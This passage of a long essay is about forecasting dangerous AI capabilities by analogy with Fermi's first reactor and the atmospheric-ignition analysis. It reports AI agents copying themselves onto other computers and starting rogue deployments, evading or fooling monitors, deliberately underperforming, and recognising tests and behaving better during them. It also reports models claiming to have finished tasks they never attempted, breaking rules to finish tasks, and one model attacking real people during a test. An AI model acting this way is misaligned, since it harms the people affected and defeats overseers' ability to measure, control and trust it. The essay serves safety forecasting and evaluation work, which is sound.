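This number, the multiplication, is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, which means the reaction sustains itself. The neutron count climbs faster and faster as k approaches 1, so it is hard to tell from the count alone where the critical point lies. But the inverse of the multiplication is 1 − k, which falls to zero at that point. Physicists can plot this inverse while the reactor is still safe and extend the curve to zero to estimate where the reactor will become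 critical.

Enrico Fermi's team built their reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, stacking layers of graphite bricks and putting uranium in every other layer. A bigger pile lost a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rose with each layer. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. The foil's activity A would have risen with the square of the pile's radius R even in a pile whose materials could only just sustain a reaction at infinite size, so Fermi plotted R²/A instead of 1/A (*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi 1952). The last column below shows where a straight line through each measurement and the one above it reaches zero.

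| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 221 | 229 | |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped building at layer 57, and on 2 December 1942 the reaction sustained itself. The early straight-line predictions of the critical layer were too low, which is the safe direction, and they improved as the pile grew.

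The design calculations overestimated how tall the pile had to be to sustain a chain reaction. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. A team that trusted those estimates and took no measurements could have started a chain reaction by accident.

The method worked partly because Fermi knew from theory what to plot. If he had plotted 1/A, the measurements at layers 29 and 36 would have led him to predict the critical point at layer 42 instead of 49. It also worked because the team added layers gradually. If they had added ten layers at once after layer 47, they would have passed the critical point when their last measurement of R²/A was still 52.

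Fermi's team could also stop the reaction. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, and any one of the pile's cadmium strips was enough to prevent a chain reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the final day, when a physicist pulled out the last control rod a foot or less at a time while Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off. One colleague stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others were ready to flood the pile with cadmium solution. Even with all the cadmium removed, k was only 1.0006 and the reaction took about a minute to double, so the team had time to react.

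### How steady improvement produces a jump

AI abilities can appear suddenly because small improvements compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.90^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every four months.

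| Month | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 12 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 53% |

A tester who ran the whole task 100 times would almost certainly see no successes at the start and probably none in month 4, but by month 12 more than a quarter of attempts would succeed. The tester could have predicted this from the beginning by measuring errors per step. If q is the chance of an error at each step, the chance of completing all 100 steps is roughly e^(−100q), so the quantity to track is 100q, the expected number of errors per attempt.

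Real tasks complicate this in two ways. First, agents can correct mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first try, but catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, is effectively 99% reliable per step. Learning to check its work could therefore raise its success rate on a 100-step task from 0.003% to 37%, even if its first-try accuracy stayed the same.

Second, one step may be much harder than the rest. If an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on 99 steps but only 1% of the time on the last, it completes the task 0.9% of the time. Its average success per step is 98.9%, which would wrongly suggest a 33% chance of completing the task. Once it does the hard step as reliably as the others, its overall success rises to about 90%.

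### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

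The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 50% to 95% raises its score from 3% to 77%. Giving partial credit for each correct digit makes the improvement look gradual. In one large collection of benchmarks, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

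Later work mostly supported the idea that finer measurement makes jumps easier to predict. In 2024, Shengding Hu and colleagues sampled small models' answers until a correct one turned up, which let them measure success rates that ordinary tests would record as zero. They used these rates to predict a larger model's performance. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear earlier. This let them predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

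But scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) examined Pythia, a family of public language models, at different points in training. Howe measured how much better the models predicted text when it repeated something they had just read. This measure is continuous, so it gives partial credit. Yet between one saved version and the next, repetition went from making almost no difference to making the correct continuation roughly 16,000 times as likely.

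Even when strict scoring creates the jump, it may be appropriate for the harm in question. An agent that completes 99 of the 100 steps needed to copy itself onto another computer has not copied itself. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a reason for forecasters to look for a smoother underlying measure, but the harm itself can still arrive abruptly.

### An early warning from inside a network

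Howe also tested whether something inside a model could give advance warning of a new ability. The ability was continuing a repeated pattern. For example, a model that has read "A B" predicts B when A appears again. The part of the network responsible, called an induction head, relies on a simpler part that forms first and looks back at the previous word.

Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values. They gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. An alarm that went off when the simpler part reached a set strength gave a median of 975 steps' warning, or about 15% of training. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the models' overall prediction error matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was mostly detecting the change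 as it happened.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to 20 new models, half with a different design and half trained on a different artificial language. The rule predicted a 300-step window in which each model would gain the ability, and 19 of the 20 gained it within their window.

An alarm that always goes off would also catch every real case, so Howe trained other models that could never gain the ability. Some read text without any repetition, and others had too few layers. None set off the alarm. Howe then tried to trigger false alarms with a language in which looking back at the previous word was useful for another reason. This time, all ten models that could not gain the ability set off the alarm.

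A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the copying behaviour, gave no false alarms on those ten models. On models that did gain the ability, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. But ten models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 26% for the trap language, and about 9% for all 33 models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability.

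The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, more than doubled the warning. Howe found that the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, and replaced the fixed window with a ratio. Under the new rule, if the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule's predictions were right for all five models in a further test.

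Howe acknowledges that this is far from a warning system for the most advanced models. The experiments covered one ability in small networks, and researchers already knew what formed before it. Nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. Developers also train one leading model at a time, so they don't have 30 near-identical runs for calibrating an alarm, or comparison models prevented from gaining the ability.

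In Howe's experiments on another kind of sudden learning, an alarm that gave 10,400 steps' warning under ordinary training failed when the training method changed, and developers change their methods often. Howe thinks developers should start by building a library of models that cannot gain the ability and testing alarms on them. This seems a sensible first step, but the library can reveal only the causes of false alarms that its builders think of.

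### Testing the parts of self-replication

Researchers who don't know what to look for inside a network can test simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for autonomous replication, in which an AI agent spreads copies of itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* uses a modified fault tree to divide the ability into four parts. An agent must obtain its model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), run them on new computers, get money or computing power, and keep its copies running without people regaining control.

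AISI turned these four parts into 20 families of tasks, such as opening a cloud-computing account or making a copy that can make another copy. It tested seven models in 2025. The best model scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a score of 50% could mean a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

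AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in simplified environments, and AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

By May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, had tested whether agents could complete the whole process of breaking into a computer, installing a model there and starting a working copy. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time and its successor Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. Both installed an open model called Qwen, because they have no access to their own weights. If fatal errors occur at random, those success rates correspond to averages of 3.0 and 0.2 fatal errors per attempt, a 14-fold reduction. Euronews'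 *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the smaller of two Qwen versions copied itself in 33% of attempts and the larger in 19%.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

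Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. This is a promising way to forecast when an ability will first appear in weaker models, because stronger models show that the ability is possible and roughly how good a model has to be. It can't be used for the strongest models, because there are no stronger ones to compare them with.

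### Do the parts add up to the whole?

AISI does not claim that passing every component test means a model can replicate itself. Zhou and Freeman's small models show why, since they could do many steps separately but failed to combine them. If an agent succeeds at each of RepliBench's four parts half the time, and the parts are independent, it will complete all four about 6% of the time. The agent also has to remember what it has done, notice when an earlier step has gone wrong, and deal with defenders' responses.

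Testers could give an agent longer and longer chains of steps to measure how much harder it is to combine steps than to do them separately. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step should complete 81% of four-step chains and 44% of 16-step chains. If it completes only 10% of the 16-step chains, combining the steps is a separate difficulty, and the whole ability could appear suddenly when a new model overcomes it, even if scores for individual steps hardly change.

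Failing a component test is also weaker evidence that a model can't replicate than it looks, because AISI's list of necessary skills depends on the route to replication that it considered. An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to pass a bank's identity check, and an openly available model doesn't need to steal its own weights. Some failures may also not reflect a lack of ability, since AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not attempted, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

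Once agents can copy themselves, the mathematics of the first reactor applies almost directly. Let r be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If r is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one copy dies out after an average of 1/(1 − r) copies. For example, if a copy survives for 10 days on average and makes a new one every 12 days, r is 0.83 and the average outbreak reaches six copies. If improved agents are only 50% faster, making a new copy every 8 days, r rises to 1.25 and the outbreak can grow without limit.

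Researchers could measure r on isolated networks with realistic defences and plot 1 − r for successive models, as Fermi did for successive layers. But r on the real internet would depend on how many devices are vulnerable and how quickly people respond, and nobody can safely measure it there. A new model can also be a much bigger step than adding another layer of graphite.

Zhou and Freeman expect copies on cheap devices to take days to double in number, so defenders might have more time than Fermi's team did. But the spread would be much harder to stop, because the copies would have no central point to switch off.

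## Arguing that a system cannot yet do the harm

If AI agents can't copy themselves onto new computers, nobody needs to estimate how often they would try or how quickly defenders would respond. Developers have often relied on inability arguments like this one, partly because it is usually easier to test what a system can do than what it tends to do. Physicists used one in the 1940s to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth.

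### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse as well, spreading the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Edward Teller raised this fear and that Hans Bethe estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't rule out such a reaction. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 without that measurement.

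Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. A fusion reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists therefore calculated

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

over a wide range of temperatures. If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

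They didn't know the true rate of energy production, so they deliberately exaggerated it. In one version of the calculation, two nitrogen nuclei could fuse whenever they touched, as if no electrical repulsion kept slow nuclei apart. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most energy that any of the likely reactions could supply. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The minimum came at more than 100 billion degrees, while nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million.

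The factor of 1.6 came from pessimistic assumptions. If nitrogen fused at a tenth of the assumed rate, for example, the real factor would be 16. A factor of 1.6 based on best guesses would be a thin margin. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Bethe (1946) wrote publicly that the concern was reasonable and needed detailed examination.

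The margin also shrank as bombs grew. Hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bomb, and physicists began to worry about oxygen in seawater too. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

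In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the physics but had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show why a very low risk estimate needs a correction. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

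P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1 in a million.

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report claimed, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table applies the same two assumptions to other claims.

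| Claimed risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in a million |

The last row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Once a claimed risk is well below 1 in a million, lowering it further has almost no effect on the corrected figure.

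Ord and colleagues base the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on retractions. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

Small chances of error can add up over a long argument. A safety study for an earlier American collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate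 was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the study's conclusion was right despite the flaw in its argument.

The corrected risk depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected risk in the first example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a risk estimate than for producing a precise one.

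When the claimed risk is 1 in a billion, extra doubt is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because nearly any other value is higher. It is harder to answer the objection that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of analysis would ever be enough. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make up for one another's flaws. For example, in the black-hole analysis he co-wrote, Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

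With AI, the chance that the argument is wrong and the chance of harm if it is wrong are both likely to be much larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's inability argument is wrong, and a 5% chance of serious harm in the next year if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.5%. More testing of the same kind might reduce the risk the developer claims from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but the total risk would stay at about 0.5%. A second argument, also with a 10% chance of being wrong, could reduce it to 0.05%, but only if the two arguments didn't rely on the same test results.

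### Setting the alarm below the danger level

To make an inability argument about AI, a developer usually names an ability that the harm requires, tests models for it, and chooses a test score that will trigger stronger safeguards. That score has to be below the level at which the harm becomes possible, because capabilities keep growing while people test models and build safeguards. The distance between the two is the buffer, which serves much the same purpose as NASA's margin for unmodelled risks.

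If ability grows exponentially, the alarm should go off at or below

danger level / (g × 2^((t + s) / d)),

where g is how many times greater the model's true ability may be than its test score, t is the time between tests, s is the time needed to prepare safeguards and d is the doubling time.

Suppose agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, and horizons double every four months. The developer tests every two months, needs six months to prepare safeguards, and thinks a test may understate a model's horizon by half. Horizons could quadruple over the two months between tests and the six months of preparation, so the developer should start preparing when a test shows a horizon of 160 / (2 × 4) = 20 hours. If the safeguards took a year to prepare, it would have to start at about 7 hours.

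The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate whether air would burn at a given temperature. AI developers have no theory for calculating when agents become dangerous, so the 160 hours in this example is a guess. If agents became dangerous at 40 hours, a model that scored 20 hours might already be dangerous when the alarm went off.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, provides for regular risk reports and external review, changes meant to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

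One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research, because models that speed up research could leave less time to prepare for every other danger. AI would reach this threshold by doubling the rate of progress, for example by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the growth in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. These are very different, since in Cotra's simple model researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to double the growth in capabilities. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, which took effect in April.

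In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR could call the risk from the July models low while finding it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, because a model should reach that threshold well before it becomes dangerous. But if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, models may get closer to being dangerous before anyone acts.

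Once a model scores close to the maximum on a test, the test can no longer show that the model is below the alarm level, and developers have to use less direct evidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated in this way.

Anthropic had used a survey of how its staff used its models to support its claim that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that case in May and found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because evidence from outside Anthropic supported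 it, namely METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation.

A developer can also change its threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change or otherwise ignore the threshold. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky without technically crossing one. Some changes are reasonable, because early thresholds were guesses and a harmless crossing is evidence that the guess was too low. But before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers also had reasons for accepting damaged booster seals after several safe flights. A developer would be more convincing if it said in advance what evidence would justify raising a threshold.

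### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, made a more limited inability argument about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored agents. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity.

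| Question | METR's findings |
|---|---|
| Means: what could agents do? | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents. |
| Motive: would they attempt harm? | They often broke rules to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of no real case in which they took egregious steps to gain lasting power. |
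| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied, and a skilled attacker could disable or fool it. |

To test the monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving agent. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most capable models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past the monitoring as the researcher did.

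METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. In its progress report, METR explained that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on how people respond as well as on what agents can do. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later fits the judgement that agents could start a small deployment, but it hardly tested whether they could make one robust, because the agents weren't trying to survive a shutdown.

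The four companies couldn't veto the report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could redact confidential information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. These limits matter most for an argument that a system can't do something, since one omitted example of the system doing it could overturn the argument.

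METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its follow-up work that autumn included reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't redact anything, but a review based on a developer's own account is less likely to find an ability the developer missed.

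### Abilities that a test doesn't draw out

One success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. Testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or it may have refused to attempt the task or failed on purpose. The difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do is called the elicitation gap.

The number of attempts matters too. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in about 5% of Palisade's self-copying tests, so a tester who allowed ten attempts would have had a 60% chance of seeing no successes. But if thousands of people use a model, agents may get hundreds of chances, and at a 5% success rate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%.

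Testers can narrow the gap between what a model does in tests and what it is capable of by running more attempts, improving the agent's tools and training the model on the task. They can also look for signs that the model is failing deliberately. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. These checks depend on the model's reasoning being honest and the developer's answers being correct.

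The remaining gap could still be large, because outside users have far more time than testers and will try approaches the testers never considered. Developers can measure part of the gap by comparing what a model scored before its release with what people later got it to do. If users typically double a model's time horizon within six months, g in the buffer formula should be at least 2 for the next model.

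### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

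Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In one of its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

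Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour and put the figure at 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour.

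A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 behaves in general.

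An estimate can be greatly distorted if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Testers will see the behaviour in only 1 run in 2,000 and underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the conditions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning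 describes the situation as a simulation.

Test recognition is mainly a problem for measuring propensity. A model that recognises a test but still performs as well as it can gives a fair measure of its ability. Test recognition therefore undermines an inability argument only if the model also hides what it can do, which is usually harder than behaving well for the length of a test. But as models gain dangerous abilities, developers have to depend more on evidence about propensity, which test recognition makes less reliable.

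### Once the ability arrives

Suppose a developer estimated a 1% chance that its agents could sustain a rogue deployment, and new tests then show that they can. The estimated risk rises a hundredfold unless the developer can show that the agents are less likely to try or to succeed than it had assumed.

An argument from propensity is that the agents could do the harm but wouldn't try. The evidence comes from behavioural tests, records of real use and studies of what happens inside the model. Rare behaviour is hard to rule out, because that takes millions of tasks in which it doesn't occur, and the model must not have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

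In an argument from control, the developer assumes that agents will try to do harm and argues that its defences will stop them. Testers play a hostile agent, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, or instruct a model to attack, and count how often the attacks succeed. The developer doesn't have to trust the model to behave well, and can fix the weaknesses that testers find. AISI argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety will depend increasingly on oversight, including monitoring during use and investigations after incidents.

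A control argument still includes a narrower claim of inability, that agents can't defeat these particular defences, so it needs its own tests and buffer. It will fail if the real agent is more skilled than the testers, or if models stop writing down the reasoning that monitors read.

The number of exercises also limits what a developer can claim. If the defences stop all 60 staged attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the chance that an attack succeeds. The invented tree for a rogue deployment assumed ten attempts a year, so this limit would allow one success every two years. To lower the limit to one success a century, the defences would have to stop 3,000 staged attacks without missing any. A developer that can't run that many can instead reduce the number of real attempts by giving agents fewer tasks and less access, or by not running the model at all.
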